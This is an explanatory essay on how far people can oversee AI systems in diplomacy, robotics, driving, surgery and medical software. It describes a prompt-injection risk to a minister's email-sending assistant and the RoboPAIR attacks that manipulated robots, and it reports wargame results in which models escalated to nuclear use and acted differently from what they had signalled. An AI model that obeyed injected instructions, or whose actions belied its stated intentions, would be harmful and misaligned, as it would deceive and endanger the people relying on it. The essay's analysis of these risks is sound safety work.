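Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister and a retired eye surgeon, put together a personal assistant in early 2026. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, hand-sized computer, and uses Anthropic's Claude as its language model. *NanoClaw*, a description he posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists WhatsApp, Gmail and a web page as the assistant's active channels.

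He values the assistant mainly for its memory. The software extracts facts from speeches, articles and conversations and stores them in a database. When he sends a question, often as a voice note, it searches the database and sends the relevant facts to Claude with the question. It also compiles the facts into pages that he can read and correct. A scheduler runs recurring tasks, such as briefings, without him having to ask.

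The agent can send messages as well as read them. The entry for Gmail is "read + send". Balakrishnan describes several safeguards. The agent for one chat group can post only to that group, an optional list restricts who may give it instructions, and a separate program supplies the passwords for outside services so that the agent never holds them. But he mentions no approval step before an email goes out. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Speech at AI Engineer Singapore* (Balakrishnan, 2026), he said that the software asks for his approval each time he gives the agent a certain kind of access, apparently to the computer's command line. That approval controls what the agent can do to the machine and doesn't cover the messages it sends to other people.

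The assistant can therefore act, but nearly all the uses he describes are advisory. It finds facts about people and countries before his meetings (he was visiting 12 countries that month) and writes first drafts of speeches, including the one he was giving. He does not describe it writing to other governments. He joked that he dreams of having it answer supplementary questions in Parliament, but said he wasn't sure this would be legal.

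In the same speech, Balakrishnan told people in authority that "you can delegate work – you cannot delegate accountability". This is close to the legal position of a foreign minister, whose words carry the force of his office whoever drafted them. But accountability alone is a weak safeguard, because a minister can take full responsibility for an email he never saw. Balakrishnan also said that a person cannot outsource his own understanding. This is a more useful requirement, because a minister who has to understand a message before it is sent must at least read it.

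His account of the security risk is less convincing. He told the audience that a hacker would get only his phone number and some summaries of foreign policy, because he stores only published material. But in his written description of the system, he says he keeps parts of it off the internet because it holds "personal and policy-sensitive content" and recordings of private conversations. Even if he now stores only published material, theft isn't the only danger. A commenter on the GitHub post asked about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message and the model follows them. An attacker who managed this could do damage by sending an email from the foreign minister's own account that assured a neighbouring country of something he had never considered.

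Balakrishnan is more cautious about AI in negotiations. He warned the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that diplomacy has long assumed a human intelligence on the other side, "one with a brain and a heart", as Mohan recalls in *AI is changing national security bureaucracy*. That assumption still holds when an AI assistant briefs him before a meeting, but his counterparts can no longer rely on it if the assistant replies to them for him.

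### Which tasks to hand over

A simple rule for dividing up this work comes from a much smaller experiment. In autumn 2024 USAID, the American foreign aid agency, gave 82 of its communications specialists access to ChatGPT, on condition that they used it only with public material. The agency planned to run the pilot for a year, but the government dismantled USAID after four months. Avdiu and Swain, in *US(AI)D*, drew on the pilot for their advice in the Foreign Service Journal in 2026:

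- *Delegate* repetitive, time-consuming tasks with low stakes to the AI, and have a person review the result.
- *Partner* with the AI on complex tasks where a person will refine the output.
- *Keep human only* any high-stakes decision, sensitive communication or matter that carries a risk to reputation.

Under the rule, a person reviews even delegated work, so the rule covers only advisory systems. It would not cover Fletcher's leave-slip agent unless someone checked every slip.

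To see how well the rule works in practice, suppose reporters ask the ministry about the patrol boat dispute, and the press office needs a *press line*, the short agreed wording that its spokespeople will repeat. Writing one is quick and repetitive, which suggests delegation. But almost anything a ministry tells the press could harm its reputation, and this line could also commit the state, as France's public statements about nuclear testing did. Under the rule, people should therefore write this line, which is the right result. Applying the rule to all press lines would work poorly, though, because the subject matters more than the type of document, and a line about the consulate's holiday opening hours needs only a quick check.

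A *reporting cable* is harder to classify. The embassy in the neighbouring capital writes home about what officials there are saying, and it wants help condensing forty pages of notes. This looks like a task for partnership, but the notes may include what a source said in confidence, and treating that as "sensitive communication" would make the whole cable human only. That reading of the rule would forbid much of what the State Department bought StateChat to do. Avdiu and Swain elsewhere allow sensitive material in an internal system built for it, which removes most of the difficulty. The analysis could still be wrong. The ministry can correct a cable before it affects anyone abroad, but only if someone notices the mistake, and the officer who was in the room is best placed to notice it.

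Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat, writes in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* that diplomats put their names to cables, so ministries must decide who is responsible for an AI-assisted analysis that turns out to be wrong. Pérez-Hernández still favours agents that prepare summaries and first drafts overnight, as long as nobody treats the results as final. Avdiu and Swain worry that junior staff learn judgment by drafting and redrafting, and that if software does that work, they may one day supervise documents they never learned to write.

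A *démarche* is a formal approach to another government, usually to protest, make a request or state a position. The ministry sends instructions to its ambassador, who delivers the message in person and often leaves a paper behind. The stakes and sensitivity justify leaving the decisions and delivery to people, but a complete ban on software would stop an official from searching for earlier protests about the same waters, or from checking that a translation has not turned "regrets" into "condemns". The four stages in the model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens give a better division of the work. Software can gather and compare the earlier notes, while people choose the position and wording, and the ambassador delivers the message.

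### Models that play heads of state

Ministries put a person between the model and the outside world, but most experiments on AI and foreign policy leave that person out. An early example was Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players bargain in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero chose its own moves rather than advising a human player. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that this work showed impressive negotiating ability and a troubling tendency to deceive, though Diplomacy players expect to be deceived.

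In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested language-model agents in simulated conflicts. Except for GPT-4, the agents seldom de-escalated, even in neutral scenarios. People in comparable wargames tend to be more cautious. Rivera and colleagues hypothesized that the models had learned from scholarship on international relations, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate, but they did not test this. Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues, in the same year, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

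Payne, of King's College London, objects that these studies mostly used single decisions or simplified payoffs, which leave no room for reputation and learning. He ran 21 longer two-player games with three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in seven kinds of crisis, including a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival. One power had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who tolerated risk.

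Both models went through the same steps on every turn:

1. Each assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. Each predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. Each chose a public signal of what it intended to do and, separately, an action, which did not have to match.

The two actions then took effect at the same time. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomatic and conventional military moves to full nuclear war. Payne adapted them from the escalation ladder that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. He gave each option a number for his own analysis, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

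At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. The models differed more in how far beyond that they went:

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, displays or threats | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
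| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In the bottom row, 7% is one case and 14% is two, because each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's cases to the accident rule, which raised choices that were already extreme to the maximum, but some footnotes in the paper describe GPT-5.2 as choosing full nuclear war. If the main text is right, only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

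The result most relevant to diplomacy is that no model in any game chose any of the ladder's eight options for concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Threats also rarely made opponents back down, who de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions.

The models' actions also often differed from their public signals. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. In the middle range, where nuclear weapons were involved, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. A foreign ministry that let one model both write its assurances and choose its next move would need to check that the move matched the assurances.

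Time limits seemed to change behaviour greatly. In the nine games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In the twelve games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak on the ladder rose from 175, the level of nuclear posturing, to 900. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. The samples are small, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. His conclusion that developers should test a model's safety under different time pressures as well as in different scenarios is still sound, because real crises usually have deadlines.

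There are other reasons not to read the games as forecasts. No people played in the tournament, so the models' choices can't be compared directly with human ones. The models were also playing assigned characters, which may account for some of what Payne calls their personalities. Gemini, for example, wrote about using its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool, but Payne had told the models that one state's leader was unpredictable. A model told to play a bold leader in a contest with a winner may behave differently when an official asks it for advice.

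None of these simulations tested how a model's advice affects officials' decisions, because the models chose actions directly and no official could overrule them. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which has links to the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, measures the diplomatic preferences of language models. A preference for escalation would matter in an adviser too, but testing its effect on officials would also require giving some of them a model's recommendation and others none, putting both groups through the same crisis, and comparing their choices.

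Payne's results suggest checking, in such a trial, whether the system leaves out concessions when it narrows an official's options. If it gave her three options and omitted every concession, she could choose only among ways to escalate. The models in his games were given concessions as options and did not choose them, which is not quite the same as failing to list them for someone else. A ministry could easily test its own system by asking it for options in past crises that ended in compromise and checking whether the compromise appears.

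Some governments may have a reason to remove the official. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. An approval step lets a leader change her mind, so an adversary may doubt that she will carry out her threat. But if both sides automate their threats, neither leader can stop an attack that begins with a false alarm.

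## When a robot's plan becomes motion

A ministry can hold a diplomatic note overnight while an official reads it. There is much less time to review a moving robot's actions, because its software has to adjust the joints many times a second to keep an arm on course or a walking machine upright. A person can still choose the task, set the operating limits and press a stop button, but cannot approve each movement.

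### Slow planning and fast control

Many AI-driven robots divide the work between two models. A slow model uses camera images and instructions to work out what the robot should do next. A faster one, which roboticists call a *policy*, turns the current goal and the latest sensor readings into movement commands. Systems that connect sight, language and movement in this way are usually called *vision-language-action* systems.

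The American company Figure has built one called Helix 02 for its humanoid robots. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers:

- *System 2* interprets the scene and instructions such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and passes a series of goals down to the next layer.
- *System 1* combines each goal with data from the cameras, fingertips and joints, and sets a target position for every joint in the body 200 times a second.
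- *System 0* follows those targets while keeping the robot balanced, and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second.

Figure gives no rate for System 2 in this version. *Leap-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, reports that the slow model in the original Helix had 7 billion parameters and ran at 7 to 9 cycles a second, while the fast policy had 80 million parameters and ran at 200 cycles a second. The fast policy therefore issued about 22 to 29 commands for each output of the slow model.

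Figure's video of its main demonstration shows a robot emptying a dishwasher, putting the dishes away, reloading the machine and starting it. The company says that the task takes four minutes and 61 separate actions, and that nobody intervened. A person could not have approved every movement, because System 1 sets joint targets about 48,000 times in four minutes. A supervisor who spent one second checking each set would need more than 13 hours. She also couldn't tell from a list of joint angles whether the robot was about to drop a plate, and a robot that waited for her in the middle of a step might fall over.

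She could approve each of the 61 actions, but approving one every four seconds would save her little effort over emptying the dishwasher herself. Realistically, she can approve the whole task once or set limits in advance, such as which rooms the robot may enter and how fast it may move.

Whether she can check anything between those two extremes depends on what the slow model passes to the fast one. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the options. Helix passes a list of numbers that a person can't readily interpret. Another system, Hi Robot, passes a short instruction in words about once a second, and a third, HAMSTER, draws a path on the camera image once per task. Qin and colleagues point out that numbers carry more information, but people and software can check words and paths. A designer who wants an approval step below the whole-task level therefore has to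 plan for it when choosing how the two models communicate.

Some systems involve a person only when the right action is uncertain. KnowNo, for example, filters possible actions down to the plausible ones and refers the choice to a person if more than one remains. This helps when a robot must choose between two similar bowls on a counter, but not when a bowl is already slipping. Qin and colleagues also caution that a model's probability for an option reflects how the model rates it against the other options on offer, not the chance that the action will physically succeed.

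The fast layer may also act on old information. If the slow model runs seven times a second, its latest goal can be a seventh of a second old before the next one arrives, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 14 centimetres in that time. In some designs the fast policy uses the latest goal no matter how old it is. *Leap-VLA* proposes measuring the goal's age and giving it to the fast policy as an input, so the policy can learn to allow for the delay. A clinician's approval of a prescription can go out of date in the same way.

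General-purpose models can also issue movement commands themselves. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, directed a simulated robot's hand from camera images without task-specific training. It succeeded in an average of 22.48% of attempts across 42 tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best specialised policy in the comparison. The model that drafts a ministry's letter could therefore also move a robot's arm, though it would fail most of the time and models this large respond slowly.

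### A separate safety controller

Figure says System 0 carries out every motion smoothly, safely and stably. But System 0 is itself a neural network, and its inputs are the robot's joint positions and body motion. It receives no camera images, so it can keep the robot upright but cannot detect that a child has walked into the kitchen.

A *safety controller* is responsible for protecting the child. It is a separate and usually much simpler system that can slow or stop the robot whatever the other layers command. It needs measurements of how far away the nearest person is, how fast the robot is moving and how long the robot takes to stop, but it doesn't need to identify a dishwasher. Engineers can test each of these measurements. Figure's description of Helix 02 does not mention a safety controller.

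Qin and colleagues argue that checks on a robot's commands belong outside the model, because attackers can persuade a model to do almost anything. In an experiment called RoboPAIR, researchers used manipulative prompts on a self-driving language model, a wheeled robot and a commercial four-legged robot, and succeeded in every scenario they tried. RoboGuard, which compares plans with safety rules before the robot carries them out, cut the success rate of such attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%. *HODAgent* (2026) describes a humanoid in which a component between the planner and the motion software checks each chosen action against that robot's limits. These checks examine what the robot is about to do, so they can complement but not replace a safety controller that detects people.

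### How much distance a stop requires

The robot arm picking parts from a bin offers a simpler case than a humanoid. Suppose that it works without a fence and must stop before a passing worker can reach it. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, a technical specification usually called ISO/TS 15066, covers this arrangement under the name *speed and separation monitoring*. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.) The robot has to stop if the distance to the person falls below a minimum, *S*:

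`S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r`

- `S_h` is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and comes to a stop.
- `S_r` is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, before it starts to brake.
- `S_s` is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- `C` is the distance a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- `Z_d` is the possible error in the sensor's measurement of where the person is.
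- `Z_r` is the possible error in the robot's measurement of its own position.

The reaction time includes detecting the person, processing the signal and triggering the stop. If speeds are constant, `S_h` is the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction and stopping times, and `S_r` is the robot's speed multiplied by the reaction time.

In this example, a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the speed designers normally assume when the sensor doesn't measure walking speed. The arm moves towards her at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The last three terms add up to 0.20 metres. The right-hand column shows what happens if the robot first waits two seconds for a supervisor to confirm the stop.

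| | Automatic stop | Stop after a two-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, `S_h` | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 2.4 = 3.84 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, `S_r` | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 2.1 = 2.10 m |
| Braking distance, `S_s` | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances, `C + Z_d + Z_r` | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Minimum distance, `S` | 1.09 m | 6.29 m |

Each second of delay adds 2.6 metres to the clearance the arm needs, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. The arm can share an ordinary workshop with people if it stops automatically, but with human confirmation it would need 6.29 clear metres on every side and would stop whenever anyone came nearer. Slowing the arm would not solve the problem, since the person's walking accounts for 3.84 of those metres.

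The approval step would make this robot either more dangerous or useless. People control the robot earlier, when an engineer chooses its speed and measures its stopping time. An emergency stop button is still useful, for example if the gripper starts throwing parts, but a designer cannot count on someone pressing it in a tenth of a second.

Companies can also use *power and force limiting*, which allows contact between robots and people but keeps any impact too weak to injure. A slow, light arm may then work right beside a person, but the limits on its force have to act automatically too.

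ISO published ISO/TS 15066 in 2016 as a supplement to ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed the specification. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the material is now in part 2, which covers complete robot installations. The Robot Report, a trade publication, also describes the specification as consolidated into the new edition, but ISO's product page (2025) still presents it as a complement to the standard. A company designing a new installation should work from the 2025 text and treat the 2016 specification as background.

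The standard would not cover Figure's robot in a family kitchen, though Figure wants to sell robots for the home. ISO excludes places open to the public or to adults who aren't at work, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025) also lists medical and healthcare robots as excluded. The arithmetic applies to any moving machine, but a kitchen seldom has a metre of clear space around the robot, and toddlers aren't trained to stay out of its way.

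### European rules for machines that learn

European law will soon require manufacturers to set limits of this kind in advance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It contains extra rules for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and operate with some autonomy. Manufacturers must design the control systems of these machines so that:

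- the machine does nothing beyond its defined task and movement space;
- the system can record data about the safety-related decisions of its safety software and keep them for a year, in case the authorities ask for proof of compliance;
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

Every machine's manufacturer must set the limits of its safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither an operator nor the machine itself may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. So a robot arm may learn a better grip, but not to get more work done by letting people come closer. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command.

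Stopping a humanoid robot can be dangerous. The Regulation requires a machine's motors to lose power after a normal stop, but a robot that balances on two legs would then collapse. The Regulation also forbids a machine to drop what it is holding. It does allow an operational stop in which the motors keep their power, as long as the system monitors and maintains the stopped condition. Designers of walking robots will probably rely on this exception, but their robots will then be safe only while the balancing software works.

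The rules are strictest when a self-evolving system performs a safety function, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the arm when one approaches. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists such systems among the six categories that an outside body must assess before they go on sale. This requirement does not apply to a model that only chooses which part to pick up, because that is not a safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to leave the protective stop to a conventional controller.

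The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or also the much more common kind that learn during development and then stay fixed. The ordinary meaning favours the narrower reading, since a fixed model no longer evolves. But regulators worry that nobody can fully predict how a trained model will respond to a new scene, and that risk exists in both kinds. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, a manufacturer that uses a fixed model to detect people would be wise to have an outside body assess it.

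An amending law has also changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the EU's AI Act. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, explains that machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems, so a manufacturer should not need two separate assessments. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the change, explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These should apply by 2 August 2028, according to the amending law's preamble. The rules on movement limits and outside assessment come first, and those taken from the AI Act may follow a year and a half later.

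### When the driver becomes the fallback

SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. The most important change comes between Levels 2 and 3, when the driver hands over the job of watching for danger as well as the car's movements.

At Level 2, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and respond to whatever the system misses. If a tyre is lying in the lane and the car doesn't slow down, she has to brake. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, including detecting hazards such as the tyre, within set conditions, such as dry motorways below a certain speed. The driver may turn her attention elsewhere, but she has to take over when the system alerts her or when the vehicle clearly fails. SAE calls her the "fallback-ready user".

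A Level 2 car already acts without anyone approving each turn of the wheel, so the change from Level 2 to Level 3 is different from the change from advice to action. A system that only warns the driver that she is drifting out of her lane is at Level 0. In terms of the four-stage model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, Level 2 automates carrying out ordinary driving, while the driver is still responsible for noticing what the system misses. Level 3 automates that monitoring too.

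A driver who has been reading her email needs time to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. The United Nations' rules for Level 3 motorway systems normally give her at least ten seconds before the car begins a safe stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 360 metres in that time. The system therefore has to deal with the tyre by itself, and the driver is a fallback only for problems the system can anticipate, such as the end of the motorway. Calling her a "human in the loop" would overstate what she can prevent.

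### How much surgical robots do alone

Surgery has a similar scale. In *Medical robotics*, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues (2017) set out six levels of autonomy for medical robots. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that the idea came from self-driving vehicles. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They graded the robots on a version of the scale that starts at Level 1.

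| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots counted by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls every movement | Not on their scale |
| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or steadies the instruments | Keeps continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs a particular task by itself | Chooses and starts the task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a strategy and carries it out | Selects or approves the strategy | 3 |
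| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions and acts on them | Supervises | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing | 0 |

The count probably overstates autonomy at the bottom of the scale. The best-known surgical robot, da Vinci, moves only as the surgeon moves its controls. Yang and colleagues would place it at Level 0, but Lee and colleagues have no Level 0, so they put it at Level 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, repeats Lee and colleagues' percentages and confirms that the surgeon still controls every movement of da Vinci.

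At Levels 2 and 3, a surgeon reviews the robot's plan and decides whether it goes ahead. TSolution One, for example, prepares bone for a knee or hip implant. Its software plans a procedure to fit the patient's anatomy, and the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. She approves the shape of the cut but not each pass of the cutter, much as the owner of a household robot would approve a task but not each movement.

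A robot with a higher level of autonomy does not always do more to the patient. Mona Lisa, a Level 3 robot, proposes a plan for taking samples from the prostate, which the doctor can change, and moves a needle guide into place. AquaBeam is only Level 2, but it removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure and that the level of autonomy does not measure it.

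Researchers also disagree about how to apply the levels. *Surgery 4.0* argues that laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling are already at Level 4, because the machine alters tissue in a programmed sequence while the surgeon only supervises. But on the scale Yang and colleagues proposed, a Level 4 robot makes medical decisions. A laser that follows parameters set by a surgeon has a great deal of freedom in carrying out the procedure but makes almost no decisions, so Level 2 fits it better.

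### The gallbladder experiments

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a surgical robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal, an operation that surgeons carry out about 700,000 times a year in the United States. They tested it on gallbladders already removed from pigs, so it did not operate on any living person or animal.

The robot performed only one phase of gallbladder removal, clipping shut and cutting the duct that drains the gallbladder and the artery that supplies it. *ImitateCholec*, which describes the training data, divides this phase into 17 tasks. The hardware was a research version of the da Vinci, which a surgeon normally controls by hand.

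As in Figure's humanoid, a slow planner directs a faster policy, but here the two communicate in words. The process works like this:

1. The planner looks at the camera images and produces an instruction for the current task. It also produces a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a signal that indicates whether the robot needs it.
2. If the signal is on, the lower policy receives the correction. Otherwise it receives the task instruction.
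3. The lower policy turns that one instruction into a path for the instruments.

The researchers recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders, according to their project page, *SRT-H* (2025). In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then showed how to recover. Recovery matters because errors add up over a long procedure. A robot that succeeded at each task 99% of the time but could not correct itself would complete all 17 tasks only 84% of the time.

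The researchers then tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not encountered in training. It finished the clipping and cutting on all eight without anyone intervening. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure. It was slower than a human surgeon, according to Donlon, though the results were comparable.

This is good evidence that the robot can recover from small mistakes during a long sequence of tasks, but weak evidence about how often it would fail, because a robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a one in twenty chance of eight successes in a row. A gallbladder on a bench also does not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. The robot still performed well when the researchers used red dye to imitate blood in one test, but dye does not keep flowing as blood does from a torn artery. The researchers claim autonomy for one step of an operation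 and fairly describe the work as a milestone on the way to clinical use.

Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise the robot and could stop it and take over at any time. How much that protects the patient depends on which movement goes wrong. In one of the team's videos, the robot mistakenly starts to clip both tubes, and the planner corrects it so that it clips only one. If the robot were about to cut the wrong tube, a supervisor would have to notice and react before the blades closed.

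Unlike a walking humanoid, a surgical robot can often hold still without harm. Its designers could therefore have it pause before each cut, show the surgeon which tube lies between the blades, and wait for her approval. Each approval would add a few seconds, and the robot would handle the thousands of small movements in between. Living tissue might shift while the surgeon was deciding, so the robot would have to check that the same tube was still between the blades before it cut.

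## How medical-device law separates advice from direction

A robot that cuts tissue is clearly a medical device, but software that only advises a doctor is harder to classify. In the United States, the FDA regulates some of this software as a device, and the maker may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. The FDA does not regulate the rest, so makers can sell it without the agency's permission.

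In December 2016, Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section excludes some *clinical decision support*, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care, from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the section. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It binds neither the public nor the agency, but developers can use it to anticipate what the FDA is likely to do.

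### The four criteria

Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of the section's criteria. The FDA applies them to each function separately, so one product can contain both kinds. The program that proposes renewing a patient's blood-pressure drug shows how they work:

1. *Inputs.* The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system that measures the body. The renewal program may use readings that nurses took at three separate visits, because the FDA generally doesn't count these as a pattern. It may not analyse a continuous recording from a wearable monitor.
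2. *Medical information.* The software must display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results, treatment guidelines or published studies. The patient's diagnosis, her latest kidney test and a guideline on blood pressure all qualify.
3. *Recommendations to a professional.* The software must support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. On the FDA's reading, it may influence her judgment but not replace or direct it. A list of options (renew the drug, change the dose, see the patient first) meets this criterion, whereas a single specific instruction does not.
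4. *Independent review.* The software must enable the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

The last criterion means the doctor must be able to check the advice and decide for herself. The FDA recommends that developers tell her which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and which facts about this patient matter or are missing. The renewal program might show the last three readings next to the guideline's target and warn that the record contains no recent kidney test. She could not check the advice if the screen showed only "Renew: 94% confidence".

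Two of the FDA's examples show how this criterion can decide whether a program is a device. Both programs rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device, even though it offers the same kind of advice and the doctor still chooses the treatment.

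The criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. The renewal program still meets the criterion if it displays all its evidence and a busy doctor accepts every proposal without looking. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing, but a test can show that doctors can review the evidence without showing that they will at the end of a long shift.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

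The 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from September 2022, transcribed in Innolitics' misleadingly titled *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022). In 2022 the FDA classified software as a device if it named a single course of action. It argued that a doctor is more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. This is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information shows it is wrong.

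Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that this rule seemed to require developers to list options even when a patient had only one suitable treatment. The FDA now says that if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, it will exercise *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. In one of the FDA's examples, the software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

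The agency has also softened its position on risk scores. In 2022 it said any score for a specific disease failed the recommendation criterion, though a separate policy already exempted simple scores in routine clinical use from enforcement. It now extends enforcement discretion to a program that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it adds genetic data whose relevance nobody has established.

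A single recommendation still fails the recommendation criterion, but the FDA has chosen not to act on the failure. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency can therefore reverse that choice later. They also note that the FDA made these changes without inviting public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

The FDA also doesn't define "clinically appropriate", as Covington observes. Several drugs lower blood pressure, so "renew amlodipine" may be the obvious choice but not the only appropriate one. The antibiotic example suggests that the FDA will read the phrase generously, since more than one antibiotic is often suitable. A cautious developer would still list any real alternatives.

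The FDA has relaxed its treatment of software that matches cancer patients to drugs. In 2022 it classed software as a device if it identified a specific approved chemotherapy drug from the patient's diagnosis and biopsy. In 2026 it lists a program that uses the same information to tell a doctor that her patient belongs to the group for which a specific chemotherapy drug is approved. This program is not a device, provided that the doctor can review the basis for what it tells her. Although the wording differs, the doctor would receive much the same advice from both programs.

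The other main change concerns urgent decisions. In 2022 the FDA ruled out time-critical uses under both the recommendation criterion and the independent-review criterion. In January 2026 it removed this limit from its explanation of the recommendation criterion and moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review criterion. It reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete references it had overlooked. Covington describes the time-critical limit as an addition to the independent-review criterion, but the 2022 version already included it there.

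The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, but it now gives a better reason, which is that the doctor may have no time to check the software's suggestion. The severity of a patient's illness doesn't turn a suggestion into an order.

The FDA has never said how many hours make a decision urgent. At its webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), which covered the earlier guidance, a questioner from Duke asked whether developers could avoid the urgency problem by predicting further ahead. Brendan O'Leary, who then led the agency's digital health centre, replied that no single cut-off applied because it depends on the condition and the setting. The 2026 examples give only rough bounds. A prediction of heart trouble within 24 hours is too urgent, while an estimate of a patient's risk of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant is not.

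The FDA also asks for less detail about how the software works. A summary of the general approach may now be enough, and developers should put the most useful information first to avoid overwhelming the doctor. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this, because the 2022 demands had seemed almost impossible to meet without revealing trade secrets. Doctors are more likely to read a shorter explanation, but it gives sceptical doctors less to question.

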